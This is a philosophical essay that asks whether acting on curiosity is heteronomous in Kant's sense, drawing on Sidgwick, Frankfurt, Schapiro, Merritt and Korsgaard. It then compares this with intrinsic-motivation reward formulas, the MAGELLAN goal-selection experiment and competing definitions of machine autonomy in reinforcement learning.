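On Kant's view, the student's action on the first night is heteronomous, but that does not make it wrong. At 4:439 he counts an action as permitted if it is compatible with the autonomy of the will, and staying up over a problem out of curiosity usually is. He does not condemn the curiosity either. In *Religion within the Boundaries of Mere Reason* (1793), he writes that natural inclinations are good in themselves, and that trying to root them out would be futile and even blameworthy (6:58). He thinks we should only tame them, so that they can fit together in a happy life.

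Kant was harsher on inclinations in the *Groundwork*, where he claims that every rational being must wish to be entirely free of them (4:428). His later view is more sensible, and the argument against material principles doesn't need the earlier one, because an inclination can be good and still be unable to supply a law.

A principle can be permissible and yet unable to be a practical law. Korsgaard (2024), in *How We Can Be Free*, explains this by distinguishing two senses of "universal law" that Kant never separates, a principle everyone *could* act on and a principle everyone *must* act on. Suppose the student's maxim is "When a question grips me, I stay with it, unless someone else has a claim on my evening." She can will a world in which everybody does this, so she may act on it. But her roommate violates no duty by going to bed, so the maxim isn't a law. The ban on deceitful promises,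 by contrast, is universal in both senses.

Curiosity can therefore have a secure place in a good life. Pendlebury describes a good agent and a bad one who both build their idea of happiness out of things they are inclined to pursue, but only the good agent leaves out whatever the moral law forbids. Kant similarly says at 6:36 that everyone has both self-love and respect for the law, and that whether a person is good or evil depends on which of them she makes the condition of following the other. A student who would drop her problem to go to the hospital puts respect for the law first, even on the night when only fascination keeps her working.

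### Sidgwick's two freedoms

"Heteronomy" also suggests that the student was not free, and some of Kant's statements encourage this reading. If a will is free only when it follows its own law, and that law is the moral law, then a thief does not act freely and nobody can blame him for the theft.

The English philosopher Henry Sidgwick (1838–1900) made this objection in 1888 in *The Kantian Conception of Free Will*, where he argues that Kant used the word "freedom" in two senses without noticing. A person has what Sidgwick calls Good or Rational Freedom to the degree that she acts on reason. He accepts this use of the word, since people speak of slaves of appetite but never of slaves of reason. Neutral or Moral Freedom is the power to choose between good and evil, and a person exercises it as much in choosing evil as in choosing good.

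Sidgwick finds both ideas of freedom in Kant. Kant needs Neutral Freedom to hold the thief responsible, so he says that the thief could have refrained from stealing and that he freely chose his whole character outside time. But to show that reason alone can move us, Kant describes freedom as a causality under immutable laws (4:446) and identifies the will with practical reason. A will of that kind cannot choose against reason, so wrongdoing has to come from nature.

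Sidgwick argues that Kant needs both Neutral Freedom and Rational Freedom. If Kant keeps only Neutral Freedom, the saint's life is as subject to natural causes as the scoundrel's, and the scoundrel expresses himself in choosing a bad life as fully as the saint does in choosing a good one. The claim that wrongdoers surrender to nature while good people realize their true selves is then "idle rhetoric", and Kant's doctrine of heteronomy must be "abandoned or profoundly modified". If Kant keeps only Rational Freedom, he loses his account of moral responsibility.

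The problem troubled Kant's earliest readers. Noller (2020) describes how Carl Christian Erhard Schmid, one of Kant's followers, accepted the unwelcome conclusion that only morally good actions are free and that the influence of the senses determines evil ones. Scholars call the difficulty "Reinhold's dilemma", after Karl Leonhard Reinhold. Noller reads Friedrich Schiller's aesthetics as an attempt to avoid it with a theory of individual freedom.

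### Taking a desire up into a maxim

Kant's best answer is in the *Religion* (6:23–24), where he says that an incentive can determine a free power of choice only if the person has taken it up into her maxim. Henry Allison named this the incorporation thesis in *Kant's Theory of Freedom* (1990). Merritt, in *Kant and Psychological Monism*, describes the thesis as a reply to critics who took Kant to hold that desires simply push people into action whenever they are not acting from respect for the law.

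On this account, the student's fascination with the problem doesn't keep her at the desk by itself. She has to treat it as a good enough reason to stay, and in doing so she adopts a maxim. Allison insists that adopting a maxim is the person's own free act, not an effect of the desire. Likewise, the thief wanted the money, but he stole it because he made getting it his principle, so he can't blame his greed as if it had forced him to steal.

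In the *Metaphysics of Morals* (1797), Kant adds that laws come from the will and maxims from the power of choice (6:226). This is close to the distinction Sidgwick thought Kant had missed. Autonomy belongs to the will as lawgiver, while a person can freely adopt a maxim based on the moral law or one based on desire. So Kant can call the thief's principle heteronomous and still hold that the thief adopted it freely.

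On the same page, however, Kant refuses to define freedom as Neutral Freedom, the ability to choose for or against the law. He regards following reason's law as an ability and departing from it as a failure to use that ability. We can hold people responsible on this basis, much as we blame a competent accountant for a careless error. But Sidgwick could ask why the thief failed to use his ability. If nature explains the failure, the thief has an excuse, and if nothing explains it, his choice is a mystery. Kant accepts the mystery and says at 6:21 that we cannot discover the first ground on which a person adopts good or evil maxims.

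Korsgaard gives a similar account of how Kant's view changed. She says that in the *Groundwork* he tended to describe heteronomous agents as driven by laws of nature, but by 1788 he had realized that they act on a principle of self-love, which they choose or at least allow to govern them. In this respect all rational agents are "in a formal sense autonomous". Her dating is a little too neat, because in the second *Critique* Kant still describes heteronomy as dependence on a natural law of following impulses (5:33). She also says that nobody can autonomously will a principle that ranks self-love above morality, so the choice to act on one must be "partly an effect of outside influences". Sidgwick would object that this partly excuses the wrongdoer, and the incorporation thesis is a better answer to him without her claim about outside influences.

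Kant's doctrine of heteronomy thus remains tenable in the modified form that Sidgwick demanded. It classifies principles by what they rest on and does not explain what moved someone to act. In About the Groundwork, McCarty similarly warns that if acting on a desire were the same as heteronomy, and heteronomy the same as unfreedom, people would be blameless for acting on their desires.

Weakness of will creates a further difficulty. Kant describes a frail person who has adopted the right maxim but finds inclination stronger when the time comes to act (6:29). The student might sincerely resolve to stop at midnight because she has promised to drive a friend to the airport at six, and still be at her desk at two. Her curiosity seems to have moved her against her maxim. Allison answers that a person like her has freely given way and hides this from herself by calling it weakness. That is no doubt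 often true, but if it is always true, nobody ever really holds a good maxim and fails to live up to it, which is what Kant was describing.

The student's defenders can also use the incorporation thesis to argue that if she freely made her curiosity into a principle, the principle seems self-given. The Kantian answer is that adopting a principle doesn't make her the source of its authority. A hiker may freely decide to follow a river, but the river still determines where he goes. The student chose to be guided by her fascination, but what she has reason to do still depends on what fascinates her.

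### Frankfurt on the desires a person stands behind

The hiker might reply that he loves the river and wants nothing more than to follow it. The American philosopher Harry Frankfurt (1929–2023) based a theory of self-government on such wholehearted acceptance. On his view, a desire is truly a person's own if she wholeheartedly accepts it, even if it does not come from reason or hold for anyone else.

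Frankfurt (2005), in *Taking Ourselves Seriously, Getting It Right*, starts from people's capacity to step back from their own minds and take a view of what they find there. He regards desires as raw material. Having a desire doesn't give a person a reason to act. "What it gives him is a problem", Frankfurt says, because he has to decide whether to accept it. Frankfurt imagines a loving father who suddenly desires to kill his son. He says that the father has no reason at all to kill him, not even the weak, heavily outweighed reason that some philosophers would attribute to him. The desire occurs in the father as a muscle spasm might, but he does not identify with it.

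Frankfurt and Kant both deny that a desire is a reason just because someone has it, and both think that something inside a person's mind can still be external to her. But Kant looks at what a principle rests on, whereas Frankfurt looks at whether the person accepts the desire. Once we accept a desire, Frankfurt says, "we are being moved just by ourselves", though this acceptance may amount to no more than weary resignation.

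Frankfurt also thinks the history of a desire is irrelevant. A person becomes responsible for her character by taking responsibility for it, whether or not she produced it. He argues that even if earlier causes determine everything we do, they limit our power, not our freedom. A person's will is free when the desire that moves her is the one she wants to move her.

His theory captures a difference that Kant's classification misses. Compare the student, who is glad that number theory can keep her awake, with a classmate who stays up playing a puzzle game she despises. Both act on inner desires, and Kant would call both their principles heteronomous. But the classmate feels overpowered and the student does not, and most people would say that only the student is in control of how she spends her evening.

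Frankfurt goes further and argues that some desires bind us. *Autonomy, Necessity, and Love* (Frankfurt 2009) distinguishes three kinds of voluntary action in which people feel they have no alternative: those needed to reach their settled goals, those required by duty, and those done out of love. The first two correspond roughly to Kant's hypothetical and categorical imperatives, but Kant has no separate place for the third. In the 2005 lectures Frankfurt defines love as an involuntary concern for the good of something for its own sake, and he allows that its object can be a nonmoral ideal. Strongly liking chocolate ice cream or Chopin's piano music does not count, but a mathematician might love number theory in this sense. She would hate to see it done badly and would try to revive her interest if it began to fade.

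His argument that such a love can bind her without making her unfree goes roughly as follows:

1. A force governs a person from outside if she submits to it unwillingly, as an addict may submit to a craving.
2. Someone who loves wholeheartedly is not unwilling, because she wants to have the love that moves her.
3. Her love still binds her, since she can't end it by deciding to, and can't help counting the good of what she loves as a reason.
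4. So her own will binds her, even though other people may not share her love.

This argument challenges Kant's claim at 4:420 that anyone can escape a hypothetical precept by giving up the aim, because the mathematician can't simply give up hers.

### What endorsement adds

A Kantian can reply that endorsing the desire still leaves the student's principle dependent on contingent attitudes. At first the principle was "Study this because it fascinates you." With Frankfurt's addition it becomes "Study this because it fascinates you and you are glad that it does." It now depends on two such attitudes instead of one, and some rational being might lack either. Frankfurt himself says that our more personal loves are not universal, and that love comes and goes even within a single life.

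A Kantian can also ask why the student's gladness about her fascination counts as her own. If occurring in her wasn't enough to make the fascination hers, it isn't enough to make the gladness hers either, and the same question would arise for a third attitude approving of the gladness. Frankfurt ends the series at wholeheartedness, where no part of the person is holding back. But wholeheartedness is also a fact about her psychology, so the question applies to it too. Frankfurt also admits that real people are usually ambivalent, and he stipulates for simplicity that lovers never waver.

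It is also unclear how love binds. *Betrayal of Love and Volitional Necessity* argues that Frankfurt brought in love partly because his earlier ranking of desires left a person's will indeterminate, and that love cannot explain how people betray what they love. If the mathematician's love makes it impossible for her to publish a proof she knows is faulty, she can't betray mathematics in that way. If it only makes publishing the proof wrong by her own standards, she can, but then we need to know why those standards have authority over her, and her inability to stop loving mathematics doesn't explain that. Kant's "ought" allows for both the obligation and the failure, since a person who breaks a promise was still bound by it.

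Frankfurt would probably grant that love is contingent but deny that this matters. In his view, nobody can work out what to care about without already caring about something. A thing is important only if it makes an important difference, so any proof of its importance must assume that something else is important. He thinks this regress can end only with what a person actually cares about. Even if we knew exactly what the moral law commands, we would still have to decide how much to care about obeying it. He concludes that no authority is higher than "the welcome necessities of our own nature".

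This is a serious challenge, because Kant admits that he can't explain how a law of pure reason comes to interest us. But Frankfurt faces a similar one. Someone can ask why being unable to help caring about a thing should give her a reason to pursue it, and Frankfurt has no deeper answer than that she can't help caring and doesn't want to stop. Kant at least separates what binds her from what she cannot resist, as in his example of yawning.

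Frankfurt also objects to Kantian views on the ground that we don't respond to sinners as we respond to fools. If immorality were a mistake in reasoning, a wrongdoer would deserve correction, not blame, and his conduct would reveal little about his character. This would be a good objection to a theory on which a thief has merely drawn a bad inference, but on Kant's view the thief has put his own advantage above a law whose authority he recognizes, which reveals a good deal about his character.

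Frankfurt and Kant also mean different things by "will". Piller (2008), in *Morality's Place*, observes that for Frankfurt, we endorse our way of life through the will and not through reason. Kant equates the will with practical reason, so he can't treat endorsement as an act of will that doesn't involve reason. When Frankfurt writes that the lover imposes love's demands on himself, he means that they come from the lover's deepest commitments. Kant would accept this and still ask whether those commitments rest on an object.

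The student, then, can largely govern herself in Frankfurt's sense even though her principle is heteronomous in Kant's. But so can Kant's steward, who steals his employer's money to buy books, provided he loves learning wholeheartedly and has no qualms. Frankfurt accepts this kind of result, since he says that free will is purely structural and implies nothing about what a person wants. The ordinary idea of being one's own master may imply nothing about this either. The real disagreement between Kant and Frankfurt is over whether the steward is bound by anything he doesn't care about. Kant says that he is. On Frankfurt's view, we can be angry with the steward and try to stop him, but there may be no mistake we could point out to him.

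### An inner animal, or habits of thought

Tamar Schapiro, a philosopher influenced by Korsgaard, tries to account for both the feeling that a desire is one's own and the feeling that it needs governing. In papers from 2009 and 2011 that Merritt discusses, she argues that an inclination is the activity of a non-rational part of oneself, which she calls the inner animal. She rejects the idea that inclinations are merely effects of causes working through us, because acting on an inclination is a way of moving oneself. She also rejects T. M. Scanlon's view that having a desire is largely a matter of seeing something as a reason.

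Schapiro's example is a thirsty hiker. On Scanlon's view, the hiker's attention keeps returning to the dryness of her throat as a reason to drink. Schapiro thinks the experience is simpler and more like the command "Drink!", with no "because" attached. She compares an inclination to the tug of a dog on a leash, which leaves the walker to decide whether to go along. Besides bodily needs, the inner animal can have tastes it gets from experience and upbringing, such as a taste for novels or, presumably, number theory. The student's curiosity would then be a part of her that pulls toward the problem, and she would still have to decide whether to follow.

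Schapiro gives three reasons for placing inclinations outside reason. They arise without our choosing them, they don't go away when we change our minds, and we don't hold people responsible for having them in the way we do for acting on them. If she is right, Kant's phrase "alien impulse" is too strong, but inclinations do lie outside reason. The student's curiosity is her own, but it has no authority over what she does.

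Merritt denies that Kant divides the mind in this way. She points out that he defines an inclination as a *habitual* desire, and that adults acquire such habits by repeatedly choosing to satisfy a desire. An inclination is therefore built from "accretions of past assent to maxims". She borrows Kant's image of passion as "a river that digs itself deeper and deeper into its bed" (7:252), in which the water follows a bed that it made itself. Likewise, the student's fascination may come over her without warning tonight, but it is as strong as it is because she has given in to it for years. Merritt concludes that people are partly responsible even for having their inclinations.

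Merritt also argues that a mere tug could not make us reflect as we should. If a woman keeps wanting to confide in a man she knows to be deceitful, her desire ought to trouble her, because it suggests something about what she values. But if the desire came from an inner animal whose demands are no part of her outlook, she could resist it and think no more about it. Schapiro can answer that people do worry about tendencies they never chose, such as a quick temper. But Merritt has a point that people who worry this way usually suspect they have encouraged the tendency.

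In a 2016 article on habitual desire that Merritt cites, Eric Entrican Wilson agrees with Merritt that inclinations, for Kant, do not come from a non-rational source. Unlike her, he still assumes that Kant divides the soul into rational and non-rational parts. Merritt thinks he bases this assumption on Kant's division of the mind into cognition, feeling and desire. She replies that this division doesn't settle whether Kant divides the soul this way, since animals presumably have all three powers in non-rational form and adult humans could have all three in rational form.

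Merritt's reading fits the student well, but it fits a child's first fascination with prime numbers less well, because that fascination doesn't come from habit. In a note at 6:28–29, Kant calls some desires of this sort instinct, a felt need to do or enjoy something of which one has no concept yet. So even if an adult's inclinations express past choices, they may have grown from something the person didn't choose.

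Acting on curiosity is still heteronomy on Merritt's reading, because she distinguishes a state that *requires* a rational mind from one that *meets the standards* of reason. Only a rational being can be vindictive on principle, but that does not make revenge reasonable. Similarly, if curiosity requires a rational mind, the student is more responsible for it than Schapiro allows, but a principle based on it still depends on an object that some other rational being might not want.

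Pendlebury takes a position between these two. He argues that a desire can start outside reason and still matter to a person's decisions, because satisfying it can be part of the happiness she necessarily seeks. The student's curiosity counts when she plans her life because her reason gives it weight, so she needn't regard it as either a brute force or a judgment. On this view, Kant can treat her curiosity as relevant to what she should do tonight without letting it settle the question.

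### Korsgaard on instinct

Korsgaard comes closer than Kant to treating action on inner drives as self-government. In *Self-Constitution* (2009), she argues that an animal's instincts serve as its principles. Because they are laws of its own nature and determine how it responds to what it perceives, an animal that acts on them is in a sense autonomous. A spider that runs toward a trembling thread is moving itself, while one that the wind blows off its web is not, and "self-governed" is a reasonable way to describe that difference.

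Kant uses "autonomy" differently from Korsgaard. He reserves it for a will, and a spider has no idea of the pattern it follows, so he would place its behavior under the heteronomy of efficient causes. Korsgaard asks whether a movement belongs to the whole creature, whereas Kant asks where a principle gets its authority. A drive can make a movement the creature's own without giving anyone a reason to approve of it.

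What is true of the spider also doesn't carry over to the student. In a passage that Pendlebury quotes, Korsgaard describes a reflective person who backs up from an impulse and asks "Shall I act?" Instinct settles what the spider does because it can't ask this question. Since the student can ask it, Kant's question about what her principle rests on still applies to her.

Korsgaard does leave room for human desires in another part of her theory. She argues that a person makes the effects of an action her own by conforming to a principle she has chosen autonomously, which is one she regards as a law for her own conduct. But she says that Kant still had to prove that the principles we ought to regard as laws are those we would regard as laws for anyone in our circumstances. Until someone proves this, the student can say that "follow what fascinates you" is a law for her, even if it may not be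 one for her roommate. To treat it as a law, though, she would have to keep to it even on evenings when she would rather not. If she drops it whenever the fascination fades, she is only following her fascination.

Korsgaard connects instincts with the way a living thing maintains itself, so a young rat's drive to explore could count as a law of its own nature because exploring helps it find food and escape routes. It is less clear that her point about animals applies to something with an inner mechanism but no life to maintain. Kant's turnspit moves by its own spring, but it roasts meat for someone else, which does nothing to keep the turnspit going.

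## How engineered curiosity is computed and what engineers call internal

Engineers build machines with inner mechanisms that make them explore, much as the turnspit's spring makes it turn. Most use reinforcement learning, in which a program (the agent) tries actions and receives a number (the reward) after each one. Over many trials, the agent learns to favor the actions that bring the most reward in the long run. The reward usually stands for something the designer wants, such as +1 for every empty can an office robot collects. To make a robot curious, the designer instead writes a formula that computes the reward from the robot's own experience, so that it receives reward for encountering something new or for learning.

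### Novelty, prediction error and learning progress

Oudeyer and Kaplan, in *How can we define intrinsic motivation?*, put many of these formulas into a common notation. Their simplest one rewards novelty. When an event happens, the agent receives

r = C × (1 − P)

where P is its current estimate of the event's probability and C is a constant. Suppose C is 1, and a robot has made 80 of its last 100 visits to the kitchen and one to the attic. If it uses these shares as its probabilities, the kitchen pays 0.20 and the attic 0.99.

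Many engineers prefer to base the reward on a count of visits. A common rule sets it at C divided by the square root of N, where N is the number of visits so far. If C is 1, the reward is 1 on the first visit, 0.5 on the fourth and 0.1 on the hundredth. Over time, this rule and the probability formula can give different rewards. A robot that divides its time equally between two rooms keeps receiving 0.5 in each under the probability formula, but under the counting rule the reward in both rooms eventually falls almost to zero.

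A prediction-error drive needs a model that predicts what the agent will sense next. The error E is the distance between the prediction and what actually happens, and the reward is

r = C × E

A robot whose model already predicts how balls roll gets little reward for watching another ball. It gets more for watching things its model predicts wrongly, which is often where it has most to learn. But some things stay unpredictable however long anyone studies them, and this drive keeps rewarding the robot for watching them.

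A learning-progress drive pays for improvement. The agent keeps a record of its average error in each kind of situation, and the reward is

r = earlier average error − present average error

Recent prediction errors have to be compared with earlier errors from the same kind of situation. Oudeyer and Kaplan imagine a robot that tries to predict the movement of a leaf in the wind, then turns to a white wall and tries to predict whether its color will change. The robot's error drops sharply, although it has learned nothing about leaves or walls. A formula that compared recent errors with earlier ones regardless of situation would reward the robot for looking away from the leaf.

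Oudeyer and Kaplan describe two remedies. In 1991 Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed measuring the error on a single situation twice, before and after the model learns from it. But a model that adjusts itself to a random picture will usually do slightly better on that same picture, so it can still get a small reward from noise. Oudeyer, Kaplan and Hafner present the other remedy in *Intrinsic Motivation Systems for Autonomous Mental Development* (2007). Their system, Intelligent Adaptive Curiosity, groups similar situations into regions and tracks the error in each region separately.

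### A worked example

Suppose a robot can push blocks in region A or watch a screen of random dots in region B. The dots are unpredictable, so its prediction error in B stays at 0.90. In A, its error has just fallen from 0.40 to 0.25. The table covers five periods of equal length, assuming the robot keeps practicing in A.

| Period | Error in A | Progress in A | Error in B | Progress in B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
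| 1 | 0.40 | – | 0.90 | – |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.15 | 0.90 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.12 | 0.13 | 0.90 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.05 | 0.07 | 0.90 | 0 |
| 5 | 0.05 | 0 | 0.90 | 0 |

In period 2, a prediction-error drive scores A at 0.25 and B at 0.90, so the robot picks B. It picks B in every later period too and stays at the screen permanently. A learning-progress drive scores A at 0.15 and B at 0, so the robot picks A. By period 5 the robot has mastered the blocks as far as it can, and A yields no more reward than B. If a third region then offers any progress, the robot moves there.

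A novelty drive's effect depends on what it counts. If it counts visits to regions, the robot goes to whichever region it has visited less. If it counts individual pictures, B keeps looking new, because a screen of random dots almost never shows the same picture twice.

The total reward from learning progress is also limited. The rewards in A add up to 0.35, which is the first error minus the last, since every error in between is added once and subtracted once. However long the robot stays in A, its total reward can't exceed the initial error of 0.40. Under the prediction-error drive, by contrast, the robot receives 0.90 per period in B indefinitely.

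An engineer could also keep the robot away from the screen by rewarding errors close to some middle value, following psychologists who thought that people prefer moderate novelty. But the engineer would have to choose that value, and Oudeyer and Kaplan doubt that a single one would suit every part of a robot's experience. The progress formula doesn't need such a value, but the engineer must still decide how far back to look and how many predictions to average.

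The engineer also decides whether the machine should seek the unfamiliar. If the reward is a constant divided by the error, instead of multiplied by it, the robot prefers whatever it can already predict, such as the white wall. Oudeyer and Kaplan would count this preference as an intrinsic motivation too, even though it discourages exploring.

### Agents that choose their own goals

Formulas similar to those for prediction can reward an agent for gaining skills rather than knowledge. The agent sets itself a goal, tries to reach it, and measures how far short it falls. Progress is how much that distance shrinks between earlier and recent attempts.

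Researchers call an agent of this kind autotelic, from the Greek for "self" and "end". It generates its own goals and rewards itself for reaching them. It needs some way to choose among goals, because most are too easy or too hard to be worth practicing. A drive toward the hardest goals would have the same fault as a drive toward the largest errors, since the agent would spend its time on impossible goals.

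Gaven, Carta and colleagues (2025), in *MAGELLAN*, tested learning progress as the way for an agent to choose its goals. Their agent was Flan-T5, a small language model with 248 million parameters. It acted in Little-Zoo, a text-only world where it could move to objects, pick them up and put them down. Each goal combined an instruction with a starting scene. "Grow lion", for example, is impossible in a scene without water, because plants need water and growing a lion takes a chain of steps that starts with plants.

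The researchers gave the agent 25,000 goals, of which 80% were impossible. Another 16% involved picking something up, 3.2% growing a plant, 0.7% growing a herbivore, and 0.1% (25 goals) growing a carnivore. Nobody told the agent which goals were possible. It had 500,000 practice episodes, an average of 20 per goal, which is very few for judging progress on each goal separately.

MAGELLAN, the method being tested, avoids this problem by estimating progress from the wording of the goals. A second trained version of the language model estimates the agent's chance of success at a given goal. The system also keeps older versions of this estimator and measures progress as the difference between the present estimate and an older one. Since the estimator learns to represent similar goals in similar ways, practicing one goal also updates the estimates for others like it. The agent chooses all its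 goals at random at first. As the random share falls to a fifth, it chooses the rest in proportion to their estimated progress.

Gaven and colleagues ran the experiment with eight random seeds and compared MAGELLAN with three other methods. One chose goals at random, one tracked progress on each goal separately, and one tracked progress on groups of goals that experts had defined in advance. Every 5,000 episodes, they tested the agent on 64 goals from each category. MAGELLAN was the only method without expert groups to reach 90% success in every category. The agent that tracked goals separately never mastered the carnivore category.

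The expert-group method learned faster than MAGELLAN because the experts had put all the impossible goals into one group, which was then easy to avoid. On goals the agent had never practiced, MAGELLAN's estimates of success were off by 0.11 on average, compared with 0.09 for expert groups and 0.53 for separate tracking. Its estimates were worst for carnivores, where they were off by 0.30. Gaven and colleagues advise against generalizing from such a small model and controlled setting. But the experiment does show learning progress working as the formula predicts, since the agent avoided the impossible goals for the same reason that the robot in the example avoids the random dots.

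MAGELLAN also changes the formula by taking the absolute value of the difference, so an agent practices a goal as much when its success rate on that goal falls from 0.9 to 0.7 as when it rises from 0.7 to 0.9. This is useful because an agent should return to skills it is losing. But the rewards no longer cancel out as they did in region A, so in principle an agent could keep forgetting and relearning the same skill and be rewarded each time.

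This agent decided which goals to practice, but Gaven and colleagues wrote the instructions and scenes, the test of success and the rule for preferring one goal to another. The part of the system that grew the lions received a reward of 1 when it reached the goal and 0 when it did not, with no reward for learning. The agent used learning progress only to choose the next goal.

### Intrinsic does not mean internal

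"Intrinsic motivation" is a term from psychology. Richard Ryan and Edward Deci, whom Oudeyer and Kaplan quote, define it as doing something "for its inherent satisfaction rather than for some separable consequence". A student who works on number theory all night because it fascinates her is intrinsically motivated, while a classmate who studies for Friday's exam is extrinsically motivated.

Engineers often use "intrinsic" to mean that the machine produces the reward itself, which Oudeyer and Kaplan call a confusion. In their terms, a motivation is internal if the reward comes from inside the organism and external if it comes from outside, for example from other people. "Intrinsic" instead describes the kind of reward.

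They illustrate the difference with a child doing homework. If he works to avoid being punished by his parents, his motivation is external and extrinsic. If he works because he thinks it will get him his dream job, his motivation is internal, since nobody else is pressing him, but still extrinsic, since the homework is a means to the job. His motivation is both internal and intrinsic only if he works because he enjoys the problems.

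Suppose an engineer moves the learning-progress calculation from a robot's own processor to a computer across the room, which sends the result back by radio. If location determines whether a reward is internal, this reward is now external. But the robot receives the same numbers for the same reasons and behaves as it did before, so it is hard to believe that its motivation has changed in kind.

Ryan and Deci's definition is hard to apply to a robot because it mentions satisfaction. Oudeyer and Kaplan replace it with one based on the work of the psychologist Daniel Berlyne, in which an activity is intrinsically motivating if its interest depends mainly on comparing pieces of information, whatever the information is about. Surprise qualifies because it is a mismatch between what the agent expected and what it perceived, whether it concerns a sound or a shape. A robot that heads for its charger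 when its battery runs low is not intrinsically motivated, because its drive depends on one reading being a measure of energy. Hunger and thirst are excluded for the same reason.

This definition doesn't mention enjoyment, so engineers can apply it without deciding whether a machine feels anything. But it classes hunger as non-intrinsic, even though hunger is about as internal as a motive can be and serves the animal's own survival. A taste for surprises counts as intrinsic even if it gets the animal killed. Intrinsic motives in this sense are therefore not necessarily the ones that most belong to a creature.

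In *Intrinsically Motivated Machines*, Barto, Singh and Lewis argue from evolution that no hard and fast features separate intrinsic from extrinsic rewards. They place rewards on a continuum, according to how directly each is tied to evolutionary success. Eating helps an animal survive today, while play helps by building skills it may need later. The survey *An Information-Theoretic Perspective on Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning* gives a similar account of curiosity, which brings no immediate selective advantage but leads to skills that do. On this account, even the student's fascination is a means to evolutionary success, although she does not regard it as a means to anything else.

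*How Intrinsic Motivation Underlies Embodied Open-Ended Behavior* (2026) reverses this dependence, treating extrinsic rewards as a means of maximizing an intrinsic objective. A robot built on this plan would recharge its battery so that it could keep exploring. This differs from exploring in order to survive, but the difference is in which reward serves the other, and both rewards could be computed in the same box.

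### The boundary between agent and environment

Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto draw another line between agent and environment in the chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes* of their standard textbook on reinforcement learning. They count anything the agent cannot change at will as part of its environment, so the line usually falls well inside the machine's casing. A robot's motors and sensors belong to the environment, and so do a person's muscles, skeleton and sense organs.

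The reward also belongs to the environment. Sutton and Barto accept that natural and artificial learners presumably compute their rewards inside their bodies, but they still treat the computation as external to the agent "because it defines the task facing the agent". If the agent could set its own reward, it would choose the highest number and have nothing left to do. Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig similarly observe in their textbook that an agent whose success depended on its own opinion of its performance could achieve perfect rationality by deluding itself.

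The learning-progress reward is internal in Oudeyer and Kaplan's sense because the robot's own processor computes it. It is also external in Sutton and Barto's sense because the part of the robot that selects actions cannot alter the formula. That part can affect how much reward it receives only by choosing what to practice.

The boundary between agent and environment depends on what the agent controls, not on what it knows. An agent may know exactly how its reward works and still find the task hard, just as a person can know everything about how a Rubik's cube turns and be unable to solve it. A robot's curiosity formula would therefore remain outside the agent even if the robot were told the formula, because the robot still would not control it.

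Sutton and Barto's rule would also place the student's delight in number theory outside her as a decision maker, because she can't decide to be delighted by tax law instead. Kant also places the delight outside her will, but he does so because her principle rests on it, whether or not she could change the delight. Sutton and Barto's rule places her hands outside her as well, and Kant's argument has no counterpart to this.

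Sutton and Barto's boundary between agent and environment also moves with the purpose of the analysis. In an exercise, they ask where to draw it for someone driving a car. The driver's actions might be turns of the steering wheel, muscle twitches or choices of where to go, and they ask whether there is any fundamental reason to prefer one answer. They add that a complicated robot may contain several agents, with one agent's high-level decisions forming part of another's situation. The Little-Zoo system fits this description because one part chooses goals and another pursues them. Even a goal that the system as a whole selected therefore comes from outside the part that pursues it.

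Elsewhere in the chapter, Sutton and Barto tell designers that the reward is "your way of communicating to the agent what you want achieved". This fits the can-collecting robot. An engineer who installs curiosity usually wants something too, often a stock of skills that will be useful later, but she lets the machine's experience determine which skills those are.

### What makes a machine autonomous

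Researchers disagree even more about when a machine counts as autonomous. Michael Luck and Mark d'Inverno wrote in 1995 that autonomous agents have goals "generated from within rather than adopted from other agents". These goals come from motivations, which they defined in 2001 as any desires or preferences that can lead an agent to generate and adopt goals. On their account, an agent is autonomous if it has at least one motivation. It need not have acquired that motivation by itself, so a single curiosity formula would seem to be enough, no matter who wrote it.

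Hooker and Kim (2019), in *Truly Autonomous Machines Are Ethical*, quote these definitions to reject them. They think engineers have mistaken autonomy for independence. A child who insists that 2 + 2 = 5, and calls this his autonomous choice, has misunderstood autonomy. In their view, behavior is autonomous action only if we can explain it by the agent's own coherent reasons as well as by its causes. A mosquito's bite has only causes, so the mosquito does not act. By this standard, a machine could generate all its goals internally and still not be autonomous.

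*Towards Teachable Autotelic Agents* (Sigaud, Akakzia and colleagues, 2021) starts from the idea that an autonomous agent decides its own rules. It concludes that a "truly autonomous" agent, one that ignores everyone else's needs and expectations, would be useless and perhaps dangerous. The paper therefore adopts a weaker definition, equating autonomy with being autotelic, or able to set one's own goals and learn to achieve them from one's own learning signals. A teacher can still influence which goals such an agent represents and how often it picks them, as adults do with children at play.

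A machine can choose its own goals without choosing the standard it uses to choose them. Yamada (2025), in *Constitutive Components for Human-Like Autonomous Artificial Intelligence*, calls a machine weakly autonomous if it chooses the means to goals that others have given it, and strongly autonomous if it sets its own goals and values and can revise them. He associates strong autonomy with philosophers such as Kant. But a machine that revises its values needs some basis for preferring the new ones. If that basis is fixed, a designer probably supplied it. If the basis can also be revised, we can ask where the standard for revising it came from.

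Rafiee and Sutton (2026), in *Toward Enactive Artificial Intelligence*, separate two questions that tend to be confused in talk of "autonomy": whether a system can evaluate its own behavior, and whether the criteria for success come from the system itself. On their account, a program that learns from labels supplied by people meets neither condition. A reinforcement learner can evaluate its behavior by the rewards that follow, but someone else has written the reward function. Rafiee and Sutton think that intrinsic motivation brings a machine closer to having its own criteria, but that to have them fully, the criteria would have to arise from the system's own organization, as a living thing's criteria arise from its need to keep itself going. This view is close to Korsgaard's account of instinct, and it makes hunger a better model than curiosity for a motive of one's own.

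In *Human Perception of Intrinsically Motivated Autonomy in Human-Robot Interaction* (Scheunemann, Salge and colleagues, 2021), 24 people interacted with a small rolling robot under two control programs. One program only reacted. The other was designed to maximize the information that the robot's past sensor readings gave about its future ones. This requires readings that are both varied and predictable, so neither a white wall nor a screen of random dots would score well. Participants rated the robot as warmer when it ran the second program.

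Scheunemann and colleagues do not conclude that the robot was really motivated in this way. They note that many consider autonomy, in the sense of self-making or self-lawgiving, necessary for true intrinsic motivation, but that such autonomy remains only a theoretical idea in robotics. On this view, "any heteronomy during the development or creation of an agent" makes its motivations extrinsic. Because people put the curiosity into the robot, the robot only imitates the intrinsic motivation of living things. The participants therefore rated how autonomous the robot seemed, and it could have scored just as well without being autonomous.

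This standard is hard to apply consistently, because the student did not make herself either. Evolution, her parents and perhaps a teacher did much to shape her curiosity. Defenders of the standard can answer that a living body keeps rebuilding itself, while a robot stays as its makers left it. That difference is important, but it concerns what the body does now, and the objection to the robot was about how it came to be. When Kant applies "heteronomy" to the will, he asks what a principle rests on, not who made the being that holds it.

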